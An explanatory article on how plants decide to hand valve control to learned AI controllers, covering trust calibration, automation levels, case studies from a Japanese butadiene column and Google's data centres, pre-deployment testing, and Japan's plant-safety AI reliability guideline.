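# When operators can trust an industrial AI with control

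## What does it mean to trust an industrial AI with control?

Industrial AI is software built on a learned model that recommends or makes decisions about a physical process, such as how far to open a valve or how fast to run a pump. Chemical plants, power grids and data centres depend on thousands of such decisions, and automatic controllers have made most of the routine ones for decades. Unlike those controllers, a learned model gets its rules from an algorithm, which fits them to plant data or finds them by trial and error in a simulator. The resulting model can contain millions of numbers that no engineer can read as instructions.

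To trust such a system with control is to let its output move equipment without a person's approval. The person who would otherwise give that approval is the operator, who supervises the process from a control room and can take it over. (The company that runs the plant is the plant owner, although official documents often call it the operator too.)

### A column, a level and a steam valve

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a mixture of liquids by boiling point. Liquid collects at the bottom, where steam boils part of it through a heat exchanger. The vapour rises and grows richer in the component that boils more easily. Suppose the liquid at the bottom should stay at 50% of the gauge's range, and one steam valve controls it. More steam boils off more liquid and lowers the level, while less steam lets it rise. If the level drops too far, the heat exchanger can run dry and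 overheat. If it climbs too far, liquid backs up into the column and spoils the separation. Steam also costs money and affects the product's purity, so whoever controls the valve has to consider more than the level.

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the control loop that does this. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with the setpoint, here 50%, and calculates a command. An actuator, here the steam valve, carries out the command, the level responds, and the sensor measures again.

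At this layer the usual controller is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) type, which dominates according to Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*. It calculates the valve opening $u$ from the error $e$, the measured level minus the setpoint:

$$u(t) = u_0 + K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

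The proportional term reacts to the present error. If $K_p$ is 2 and the level reads 54%, it opens the valve 8 percentage points beyond its resting position $u_0$. The integral term keeps growing while an error persists, which removes the small offset that the proportional term alone would leave. The derivative term reacts to how fast the level is changing. An engineer tunes three constants and can then work out on paper what the controller will do.

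Plants often use model predictive control when several valves and targets affect one another. The controller uses an explicit mathematical model of the process. At each step, it predicts how level and purity would respond to various sequences of valve moves, chooses the sequence that best meets its objective within the limits, makes only the first move, and then repeats the calculation with new measurements. Bloor and colleagues list its weak points as heavy computation, uncertainty, and strongly nonlinear processes.

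A distributed control system connects the control loops across a site. A supervisory computer sends setpoints to local controllers and collects their data, while operators watch the process on screens and change setpoints when necessary. Interlocks are separate from this system. On the example column, an interlock might shut the steam valve whenever the level falls below 10%, whatever the controller commands. It only compares one measurement with one fixed number. Hazardous plants put such protections in a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic and valves. NIST notes that plants often keep this system independent so that a failure of the normal controls cannot disable it.

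Engineers can add a learned model at several points in this structure. It can estimate a quantity that no instrument measures continuously, such as purity between laboratory samples. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) treats this "soft sensing" as one of the main industrial uses. The model can also adjust the PID constants or choose setpoints for conventional controllers to follow. It can even set the valve itself, as a Yokogawa system does on a butadiene column in Japan.

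A model's position in the control system affects what its errors can do. If it picks a poor setpoint, a PID controller still holds the level steady at the wrong value, and the operator may have time to notice. When a model sets the valve directly, only its programmed limits and the interlock are between its output and the steam. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from nine government agencies, describes predictive models as typical of the operational layers and large language models as typical of the business networks above them. That division is already becoming less strict in research. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, July 2026), a language model wrote new purity setpoints for a distillation column every five minutes, although the column was simulated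 and conventional controllers still controlled the valves.

### From advice to closed loop

Handing over control is a matter of degree. The standard scale for describing the degrees has ten levels. Sheridan and Verplank proposed it in 1978, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later built it into a broader model. Applied to the steam valve, the levels look like this:

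| Level | What happens at the steam valve |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator works out the valve position without help |
| 2–4 | The AI offers every option (2), a short list (3) or a single recommendation (4); the operator chooses and sets the valve |
| 5 | The AI makes its recommended move if the operator approves |
| 6 | The AI makes the move unless the operator vetoes it within a fixed time |
| 7 | The AI makes the move, then always informs the operator |
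| 8–9 | The AI makes the move and informs the operator only on request (8) or only when its own logic selects the event for reporting (9) |
| 10 | The AI acts with no reference to the operator |

Levels 2 to 4 correspond to advisory mode, in which the AI makes a recommendation and a person carries it out or rejects it. From level 7 upwards the AI runs in closed loop, meaning that its output goes straight to the equipment without approval. (Control engineers also use "closed loop" for any loop with feedback, including every PID controller.) The step from level 5 to level 6 is a large one, because if the operator is busy elsewhere, the AI's move does not happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

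Parasuraman and colleagues also separate four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. On the column, gathering information means reading the level and flow sensors. Analysis might be a forecast that the level will reach 60% in twenty minutes. The decision is to open the valve from 40% to 46%, and the action is moving the valve. An advisory system can automate the first two functions completely, automate the decision only to level 4, and leave the action to a person. A plant owner who asks only whether the AI is "autonomous" will miss these differences. The operator of that advisory system still depends entirely on automated analysis, so a wrong forecast can mislead them even though they keep the formal right to decide.

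An ordinary PID loop already sits near the top of the scale, since nobody approves its individual moves. Plants accepted long ago that a machine may move a valve without approval, partly because engineers can inspect the rule it follows. Rosenthal points out that with a learned controller, the evidence lies in the model's weights, and people can audit its behaviour only after the fact, if at all. The case for a high level of automation then has to rest much more on how the system has behaved.

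The level also changes the operator's job. Lee and Seppelt's *Human Factors in Automation Design* describes paper mills where automation moved operators from the plant floor into control rooms, away from the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had used to judge the process. Nobody had listed those cues as part of the control system. Researchers dispute how well the ten levels predict such effects. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, agree that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The scale is safer for describing who has permission to do what than for predicting how people will use that permission.

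### Reliability, trust and reliance

Three terms that are often used interchangeably need separate definitions here. Reliability is a property of the system, the probability that it does its task correctly for a stated time under stated conditions. For the column, that might be a 98% chance of keeping the level between 45% and 55% for thirty days, provided the feed flow stays within 10% of normal. The 98% figure means very little without the time and the conditions.

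Trust is an attitude of the operator. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the definition that much of the field uses, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions hold in a control room, where the operator cannot be sure how the feed will change in the next hour and will have to answer for ruined product or a shutdown.

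Reliance is whether the operator leaves the AI in charge, follows its advice or takes over. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. Lee and See place trust in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, with other influences along the way, including workload, self-confidence and lack of time. An operator with three alarms to deal with may leave the AI on the steam valve while trusting it very little. Another may trust it and still take over, because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A log showing that the AI was on for 99% of the month therefore records reliance, which could be due to well-founded trust or to a short-staffed shift.

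Lee and See trace trust to three kinds of information: performance (what the automation has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). They add that trust based on only one of these tends to be volatile. This is a problem for learned controllers, because if operators cannot follow how the model arrives at a valve position, their trust depends largely on its recent performance, and one night of unusual behavior may undo months of trust.

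Safety and cost depend on how well trust matches the system's actual capability, and Lee and See describe that match in three ways.

Calibration is how well an operator's trust matches the system's capability. Suppose the column's AI handles 95 of every 100 feed changes without help. An operator who expects to step in about five times in a hundred is well calibrated. Expecting never to step in is over-trust, and expecting to step in half the time is distrust.

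Resolution is how sharply trust changes as capability changes. Suppose engineers retrain the model twice, and the share of feed changes it handles rises from 70% to 90% to 99%. If the operator trusts all three versions about equally, resolution is poor, even though that level of trust may be right for one of them.

Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system and the right moment. In Rosenthal's simulated column, the language-model agent's best results at moving to new purity targets had an accumulated error at most about 36% of model predictive control's. When the task was to hold steady against disturbances, its error was about ten times larger. An operator who watched a week of clean target changes would learn almost nothing about how that agent copes with a surge in feed. If a level sensor fouls slowly between cleanings, trust in the AI should also change over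 time, falling as the cleaning date approaches and recovering afterwards.

Trust can be well calibrated overall and still have poor specificity. Suppose 90% of an AI's tasks are target changes, which it gets right 99% of the time, and 10% are disturbances, which it gets right 60% of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60, or about 95%. An operator who trusts the AI at 95% for every task is right on average, but trusts it slightly too little during target changes and far too much during disturbances.

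### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) gave the field its terms for relying on automation too much or too little. Misuse is over-reliance, in which operators leave the automation in charge or accept its output when they shouldn't, and monitor it poorly. Disuse is neglecting or under-using automation that would have helped. The paper also uses the term abuse for managers and designers automating a function without considering how this affects the people who supervise it, and argues that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse.

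Disuse can be a reasonable response to false alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley identify as a common cause. A learned detector might catch 99% of real faults on the column and raise a false alarm in only 1% of healthy checks. If one check in a thousand coincides with a real fault, then 100,000 checks produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about ten alarms in eleven are false. An operator who sees this pattern has good reason to stop responding, but will eventually ignore a real fault.

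Switching off a good AI controller hurts the plant as well as the vendor. Lee and See cite operators in paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits that the mills had expected. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article that Yokogawa sponsored, reports that the AI on the butadiene column in Japan used about 40% less steam than manual control. With a saving of that size, a column that uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour under manual control would waste 4 tonnes for every hour the AI was needlessly off. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recounts that during the Japanese system's early running, operators telephoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Manual control also fails at times, so the fair comparison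 for an AI is with the person or conventional controller that would replace it, at that hour and with that workload.

Disuse usually wastes a little steam and operator attention every day. Misuse may do no harm for a year and then a great deal in an afternoon, which makes it easy to overlook in the monthly figures. A plant owner cannot remove one error simply by pushing operators towards the other, because the right amount of reliance depends on how well the AI does the task.

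The decision to hand over the steam valve therefore depends on two separate questions. The first is how reliable the AI is at this task, on this column, across the conditions it will meet. Tests, monitoring and the operating record provide evidence about that. The second is whether the operators' reliance on the AI matches its reliability. Someone has to look at when operators take over, when they leave the AI alone, and whether those habits change when its performance does, because testing the model can't show how operators use it.

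## How have plants handed control to AI so far?

The most complete public account of a learned model taking over valves in a chemical plant is about the Japanese butadiene column, in Yokkaichi. Butadiene is a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, when the business became ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, which makes control systems, supplied the AI.

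### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the team looked for a process that still needed frequent manual work, had useful data and offered a real gain, Control Global reports. The company did not want to replace conventional controllers that already worked well. On this column, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Engineers had tried and failed to automate the valves with conventional methods, partly because rain or snow could suddenly change the air temperature and upset the column. The AI therefore had to outperform busy operators, which is easier than outperforming a well-tuned controller.

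Work began in August 2020 with a government subsidy for industrial safety. Engineers built a simulator of the column, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to run the simulated column by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward for good results. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, says that designing this reward is the key to the method. A reward based only on saving steam, for instance, would teach the model to shut the steam valve.

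The engineers then checked the model against live data and past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. They assessed whether control was stable, whether the product stayed within specification, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). If they found its behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear, they trained it further.

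The AI then ran in advisory mode for six months. It proposed valve settings, and operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. One proposal every 15 minutes, round the clock, would come to about 17,000 over that period. Neither Yokogawa nor Control Global reports how many proposals the operators rejected, which a second plant considering the same step would want to know.

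The AI ran in closed loop for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators never took over manually, and the plant made no off-specification product. Fixed rules limited what the AI could do, the plant's interlocks stayed active, and the two companies had planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

During those 35 days, operators made the calls asking to stop the AI. They apparently didn't stop it, since the run had no takeovers. But operators who ask permission first are not entirely free to take over, so the lack of takeovers may partly reflect how their calls were answered. The staff Yokogawa interviewed said they had no worries because the plant had safety instrumentation and could return to ordinary control at any time.

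In the same interview, staff said that the operators had become comfortable with the AI and that its reliability was "100%". They didn't state a time period or conditions for that figure, so it is better evidence of their trust than of the system's reliability. The team also said that the AI kept the level within about 5% of the target, and that they hoped to get that down to 2%.

After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for about a year, through seasonal temperature changes of around 40°C, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. The 40% steam saving comes from this period. It is relative to the steam the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level under manual control, not to the whole site's steam use. By 2026, according to Sakura, the AI had been in routine use for more than four years without a problem caused by the model.

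Yokogawa's accounts are hard to reconcile on whether the same model stayed in use after a shutdown. In its 2023 announcement, the company cited the model's continued use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown as evidence of robustness. According to its later case study, a new and more stable version of the model started up in April 2022, just after a shutdown. The two statements could refer to different shutdowns. The difference matters to a plant owner who hopes to change the equipment without changing the model.

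A separate ENEOS project, at the Kawasaki refinery, began with a much shorter run. *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021), from the AI company Preferred Networks, reported two consecutive days of autonomous operation on a butadiene extraction unit. Preferred Networks and ENEOS began continuous AI operation of that unit in January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). A year later they added a crude oil distillation unit, which has 24 key factors to control and 930 sensors to monitor, according to ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

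### Google's data centres

Operators' complaints led Google to adopt closed-loop control for data-centre cooling. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators vetted and carried out themselves. The operators learned from it, for example, that spreading the cooling load over more equipment saved energy. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they found carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get the energy savings without the manual work.

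In the direct control system that Google announced in 2018, the AI reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the AI sends the best permitted combination to the site. The local control system then checks the instructions and carries them out without human approval.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, two of which filter the AI's actions before they take effect. In the first, the AI estimates its uncertainty about each candidate action and discards those with low confidence. The second checks the chosen actions twice, first against constraints that the data-centre operators defined and then against the local control system's own constraints.

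Two more mechanisms operate while the AI is in control: continuous monitoring for safety constraint violations, and constant communication between the cloud software and the site.

The remaining four deal with taking control away from the AI. A violation triggers automatic failover to a neutral state, and a smooth transfer prevents sudden changes in the equipment. Conventional rules and heuristics serve as the backup controller. A human override is always available and takes precedence over the AI.

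Google also narrowed the AI's operating range, accepting smaller energy savings in return for safety. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao credit the extra data. But they measure the improvement against the sites' performance before AI control, so other changes made in the meantime may account for some of the gain.

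The most detailed later publication from Google and DeepMind, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), reports tests of a similar algorithm in other buildings. The algorithm controlled the chilled-water plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building, alternating daily with a conventional rule-based controller for about three months at each site. The researchers compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load, and found that the AI saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other. These savings are smaller than Google's 30%, but the comparison is fairer because both controllers ran the same equipment in the same season.

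Luo and colleagues report problems with both the training data and the limits on the AI. The old controller had made nearly the same choices every day, so a model trained on its records learned to predict energy use while ignoring the actions. Such a model can score well on past data and still be useless for choosing what to do. Building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but struggled to list every one in advance. The team set 59 constraints on actions and 24 on future sensor readings, and some combinations of the action constraints left the AI with no permitted action.

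Uptime Intelligence's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the data-centre industry still cites Google's 2016 claim of up to 40% less cooling energy, and warns that such savings are not always comparable between sites. There is also some doubt about what kind of controller Google uses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning because there is no public primary source. Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to Google's, which is some evidence that Google uses reinforcement learning, but the details of the data-centre system remain unpublished.

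### Fadhili and Ruwais

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses the same learning algorithm as Yokkaichi on a larger process. Its acid-gas-removal unit washes natural gas with an amine solution, which absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, and then heats the solution with steam so it can absorb more. Several AI agents control this process directly. Yokogawa (2025) describes a three-phase rollout that began with parts of the unit and ended with its core process. In early results, the unit used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and it needed far fewer manual interventions, although the detailed evaluation was still under way.

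The agents may act without approval, but Yokogawa has not specified which valves or setpoints they control or how far they may move them. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the plant's safety and interlock functions remained intact. The magazine also says the agents can adapt to situations not covered in their training, while Yokogawa's own definition says they can do this only "to a certain extent".

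Honeywell's Experion Cognition, at the Ruwais petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, looks for abnormal situations and helps to deal with them, while the AI at Yokkaichi and Fadhili adjusts the process continuously. Borouge, which owns the complex, ran trials in 2025 and announced a completed proof of concept in January 2026. Honeywell (2026) says the system both makes recommendations and automates decisions, and reports that in several pilots it predicted alarms five to ten minutes ahead on average.

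Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) reports that the system can, on its own, replace a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value. Every controller that uses the sensor will then act on that value. Honeywell's Colin Hams says that plant experts verify each of the software's responses beforehand, so it does not invent them during operation. Plants can start with fixed rules and add machine learning as data accumulates.

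The companies have not specified which of these actions the system took without approval at Ruwais. They have also given only estimates of potential benefits, such as an efficiency gain of up to 20% in *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026). In its June announcement, Honeywell describes bringing autonomous control rooms "into production", but according to the same text, Borouge is still assessing whether to extend the technology.

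### Plants that keep a person in between

Other companies have put AI into live plants but kept it in advisory mode. The German chemical producer Evonik uses models at Marl and Antwerp that recommend operating conditions within seconds, using more than a million pre-calculated simulations. Operators review the recommendations before adjusting anything. Evonik introduced a dashboard based on the models in late 2024, and daily steam use in one distillation process then fell by an average of 6%, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. Plants can evidently get some of the benefit without giving AI control, although Evonik is also developing a way to transfer the results to its control systems automatically.

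In Singapore, Evonik is testing a different supplier's models, and operators again make the changes. Evonik and Imubit (2026) say any later deployment will depend on a review of the results and on Evonik's safety procedures.

In November 2026, Timo Lindfors, who runs the networks business of the IT company Advania, told ETN that he knew of no industrial network in Finland where AI makes changes without human approval. He meant the data networks that connect industrial equipment, so his statement doesn't rule out Finnish plants where an AI sets valves. But his reasons for caution also apply to controlling a plant. A wrong change can stop production, and many critical sites already require a second expert to check a human colleague's changes. Lindfors wants an AI to explain each change and present a plan for reversing it before anyone lets it act alone.

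A plant may keep its AI in advisory mode for reasons other than doubts about its reliability. Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* reports a Schneider Electric survey of energy and chemicals executives in which upfront cost was the most common barrier to autonomous control, and 27% named resistance to organisational change.

### Simulate, advise, act within limits, widen

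These projects follow roughly the same sequence. Engineers test the AI on a simulator, let it advise operators, allow it to act within limits, and widen the limits if it does well. Mistakes become more serious along the way. A bad move does no harm in a simulator and wastes perhaps a minute of an operator's time in advisory mode, but in closed loop it reaches the equipment.

| Site | Simulation | Advice | Closed loop | Widening |
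|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi | Plant simulator | Six months | 35 days, then routine use | Staff hope to add other processes |
| Google data centres | None described; learns from operating data | From 2016 | Announced in 2018, in a narrow range | Planned in 2018 |
| Fadhili | Plant simulator | None described | In three phases | From parts of the unit to its core |
| Ruwais | None described | Part of the system | Some automated decisions | Under assessment |
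| Marl and Antwerp | Over a million pre-calculated cases | In use | In development | Not yet relevant |

Advisory mode doesn't fully test an AI for closed-loop control, because if operators reject its strangest proposals, nobody sees what the plant would have done next or whether the AI would have recovered. It does give operators time to learn how the AI behaves. Sakura credits the long review at Yokkaichi with helping operators understand and trust the model, although some still reached for the phone after six months of it.

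Plants have mostly yet to take the last step, widening the AI's operating limits. Google said in 2018 that it would expand the AI's operating range as the technology matured, and Lindfors expects limits to loosen "as things work". At Kawasaki and Fadhili, widening meant giving the AI more equipment to control rather than letting it move the same valves further. The companies describe how long each stage lasted but give no numerical standard that the AI had to meet before moving on.

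### Who tells the story

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell the systems or from customers who chose them. They know the plants best, but they also decide what to publish. They report energy savings and days of continuous running, but seldom report how often operators took over or the AI reached a limit. Trade coverage is less independent than it seems. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article on Yokkaichi, and the savings Engineer Live reported for Fadhili match those in Yokogawa's announcement.

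Unsuccessful trials are much harder to find than successful ones. If twenty plants tried closed-loop control and only the eight that kept it announced their trials, a reader would find eight successes and no failures. The choice of process also favours success. At Yokkaichi, the team picked a column with good data and a clear objective, where operators could return to the old method at once. A similar result on a process with fewer of these advantages would be more informative.

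*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few published reports of disappointing results. The university researchers tested a learned controller for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. In a 90-day simulation, the network cost 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to run with the learned controller, compared with 8.8 cents with the existing rule-based one. Over three days on the real network, the learned controller cost more, at 8.6 cents against 8.3. The water also averaged 3.5°C below the target temperature, compared with 1.1°C below it under the old rules.

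The trial lasted only three days, and the two controllers started from different conditions. But the simulator's totals for electricity and gas had come within about 6% of measurements from the real system. The new controller ran stably, so the researchers found the problem only by comparing it with the controller it had replaced.

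## What can tests before handover establish?

In Darmstadt, a learned controller that had cut costs in simulation raised them on the real heating network. Tests before handover can catch many faults, but each leaves something out, most often the real plant's response to the AI's actions.

### Past data

The simplest test uses held-out historical data, which are plant records that engineers keep back from training. This works well for a model that only predicts. If a soft sensor estimates product purity, engineers can run it on last year's readings and compare each estimate with the laboratory result. The comparison is fair because the estimate would not have changed the purity. Engineers should hold back whole weeks rather than random minutes, because readings taken a minute apart are nearly identical.

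A controller is harder to test this way because its output changes what happens next. Suppose the records show that the level was 54%, the operator opened the steam valve from 40% to 43%, and the level fell to 51%. From the same readings, the AI would have opened the valve to 48%, and nobody knows how the level would have responded. Engineers can count how often the AI agrees with the operator, but this would count every improvement on the operator's decision against the AI and reward it for copying mistakes.

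Statisticians have a partial remedy, which is to give more weight to the occasions when operators happened to do what the AI would have done. For single decisions, the estimated average result under the AI is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the set of readings, $a_i$ the operator's action and $r_i$ the result, such as steam saved. The operators take that action with probability $\mu$, and the AI would take it with probability $\pi$. If the operators never took the AI's preferred action, there is no result to weight for that action.

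The probabilities multiply over a sequence of decisions. Operators at Yokkaichi adjusted their valves about every 15 minutes, or 32 times in an eight-hour shift. If they had a 50% chance of making the AI's move each time, about one shift in 4.3 billion would match all of the AI's moves. The problem is worst where operators follow a steady routine, as Luo and colleagues found with cooling plants.

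Past data can reveal some faults in a controller. Engineers can run a year of recorded readings through it and check whether its proposals stay within limits and whether they jump when a sensor fails.

### Simulators, real hardware and shadow running

A simulator models how the physical system would respond to the AI's actions, which the records don't show. Engineers can repeat the same rainstorm a thousand times, simulate a broken pump, and see whether the AI recovers from its own mistakes. The results are only reliable to the extent that the simulator behaves like the real system.

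In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the plant's real control equipment, or a copy of it, to a simulated process. The AI sends its commands over the same network and in the same format as it will in service. This exposes mundane but serious faults, such as a valve command sent as 0.46 instead of 46, or a failure to hand back control when the network drops out. Because the process is still simulated, errors in the process model remain.

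In shadow running, the AI receives live readings from the plant and a computer records its choices. Unlike in advisory mode, nobody carries them out. Engineers learn how the AI performs with noisy sensors, missing values and real weather, and can study the moments when its choices differed most from the operators'.

However, shadow running, like advisory mode, doesn't show whether the AI would recover from its own mistakes. If the AI tends to open the steam valve slightly too far, the next reading is still normal because the operator sets the valve correctly. In closed loop, the level would start to drop.

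### The gap between simulator and plant

Simulators can go wrong in two ways, according to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey covering the control of particle accelerators. They can misrepresent the physics from the start, or the real equipment can drift while the simulator stays the same. On a distillation column, for example, the heat exchanger fouls over time, so a simulator that was accurate in January may overstate the effect of steam by June.

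Engineers can rarely move a simulator-trained controller to physical equipment without further training, according to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* (2026). *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes retraining the controller on data collected from the real process. This may improve its performance, but the retrained controller is no longer the one that passed the tests.

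Domain randomisation avoids some of this retraining. Engineers vary the simulator's properties during training so the controller learns to cope with many slightly different plants. The accelerator survey cites two groups that used it to move controllers to real machines with little or no further training. The gap can therefore be small, but only a trial on the real equipment can confirm that.

The Darmstadt researchers had calibrated their simulator against the real heating network. Several calibrated values ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, which Lademann and colleagues take as a sign of remaining errors in the model or the measurements. There were also warning signs in simulation, where the controller kept the heat storage permanently active, switched it frequently between charging and discharging, and never used one of the two combined heat and power units. It did the same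 on the real network. The simulated cost alone would not have revealed this behaviour, but an engineer who watched the controller's actions might have questioned it before the trial.

### The Japanese plant-safety guideline

How much testing an AI needs depends on what it could damage. Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes gives plant owners a procedure for deciding how much testing to do in its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), now in their second edition. The procedure starts from the purpose of the whole system and works down to the model.

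Quality in use is what the whole system should achieve for its users. External quality is what the machine-learning component must deliver for that to happen, and covers risk avoidance and performance. Internal quality concerns how engineers design, train, test and maintain the component.

Risk avoidance has four levels: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. These are grades, not probabilities, and are based on the safety integrity levels (SILs) that engineers use for protective systems, which run from 1 (the least demanding) to 4. Level 1 for an AI corresponds to SIL 1, while levels 0, 0.1 and 0.2 subdivide the cases that need no SIL. A SIL 1 protection that acts only when needed fails, on average, between one time in a hundred and one time in ten. The ministries do not allow machine learning to perform any safety function that needs SIL 2 or higher.

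Engineers first decide whether the plant's safety systems need a full SIL assessment. They can skip it if, for example, a conventional hazard study has shown that the AI can neither start nor spread a dangerous event. They then look up the level in a table:

| Worst result of an AI mistake | AI acts directly | AI decides, a person confirms | AI informs, a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of at least ¥100 million | * | * | * |
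| Injury needing medical care, or at least ¥10 million | * | * | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or less than ¥10 million | * | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| As above, but people could easily avoid the harm | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An asterisk means that the table alone cannot determine the AI's level, and the engineers must carry out a full SIL assessment or change the design. The level is 1 if the assessment assigns SIL 1 to the AI, and 0.2 if it assigns no SIL. If it assigns a SIL higher than 1, the engineers must change the design.

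Independent protections can lower the level in two ways. The first is an interlock that limits the damage, which moves the case to a less severe row of the table, provided the engineers can justify its reliability. The second is an external safety mechanism, the ministries' term for separate logic that constantly checks the AI's output and limits or overwrites it. This lowers the level by one step, for instance from 0.2 to 0.1, but does not remove an asterisk. Every level in the table is based on the assumption that mistakes are likely, so a plant owner cannot argue for a lower level on the grounds that the AI rarely makes them.

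Performance has its own levels, from 0 for exploratory work to 2 for mandatory or very demanding targets. The risk and performance levels each set a requirement for how thoroughly engineers must address internal quality, and the stricter requirement applies. Risk level 0.1 or performance level 1 requires internal level 1, risk level 0.2 or performance level 2 requires internal level 2, and risk level 1 requires internal level 3.

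### The procedure applied to a column

The ministries' example of operation optimisation is an AI that suggests operating settings to a person. The *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, applies it to JSR's butadiene plant, where operators still decided whether to use the AI's output.

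The companies wanted the system to keep equipment within its safe specifications, give stable output in varied conditions and use less energy than before. Their external quality requirements therefore limited the AI's output to a safe range and set minimum levels for its accuracy and the plant's energy efficiency.

Suppose a bad setting could cause ¥5 million of damage but no injury. If the AI only gives advice, its risk level is 0.1. If its energy target is a best-effort goal, performance level 1 applies, and the engineers have to meet internal level 1.

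If the plant owner removes the operator's decision and changes nothing else, the AI moves to an asterisk. If a full assessment then finds that it needs no SIL, it goes to risk level 0.2 and internal level 2. But if a reliable interlock would keep the damage insignificant, the level is 0 even in closed loop. Under this procedure, a plant owner can gain more from a good interlock than from a better model.

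The engineers then work through the eight internal qualities:

| Internal quality | On the column |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency of requirement analysis | Define the feeds, loads and seasons that the AI must handle, and those it must not |
| Coverage for distinguished problem cases | List risky combinations, such as an unusual feed during a change of procedure |
| Coverage of datasets | Collect enough data for each case, including bad weather |
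| Uniformity of datasets | Keep cases in the proportions in which the plant meets them |
| Correctness of the trained model | Test the output, having decided beforehand how to treat errors |
| Stability of the trained model | Check that small changes in readings do not cause large changes in output |
| Reliability of underlying software systems | Check the software, and any differences between the development and plant computers |
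| Maintainability of qualities in use | Monitor results, and update the model when equipment or procedures change |

Coverage conflicts with uniformity because covering a rare fault well requires many examples of it, while keeping the data in realistic proportions allows very few. The ministries ask engineers to balance the two.

They also require testing before start-up for reinforcement learning, even though such a system could keep learning in service. For the butadiene column, the companies tested the simulator-trained AI on the past year's data from the real plant. This guards against an AI that has learned the simulator's quirks. But operators were controlling the column when the data was recorded, so the test could not show how the column would respond to the AI.

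The procedure sets no limit on how often an AI may be wrong. The Liaison Council leaves numerical targets to the plant owner and the vendor, so two systems at level 0.2 may have quite different error rates.

### Too few faults to test on

Well-run plants produce little data about abnormal conditions. In the ministries' example of early-warning detection, where an AI looks for signs of trouble 20 minutes to a few days ahead, engineers work around this by training the model only on normal operation. The model raises an alert when readings leave the normal range. After checking the simulator, engineers test the model on simulated faults and on the few real ones in the records.

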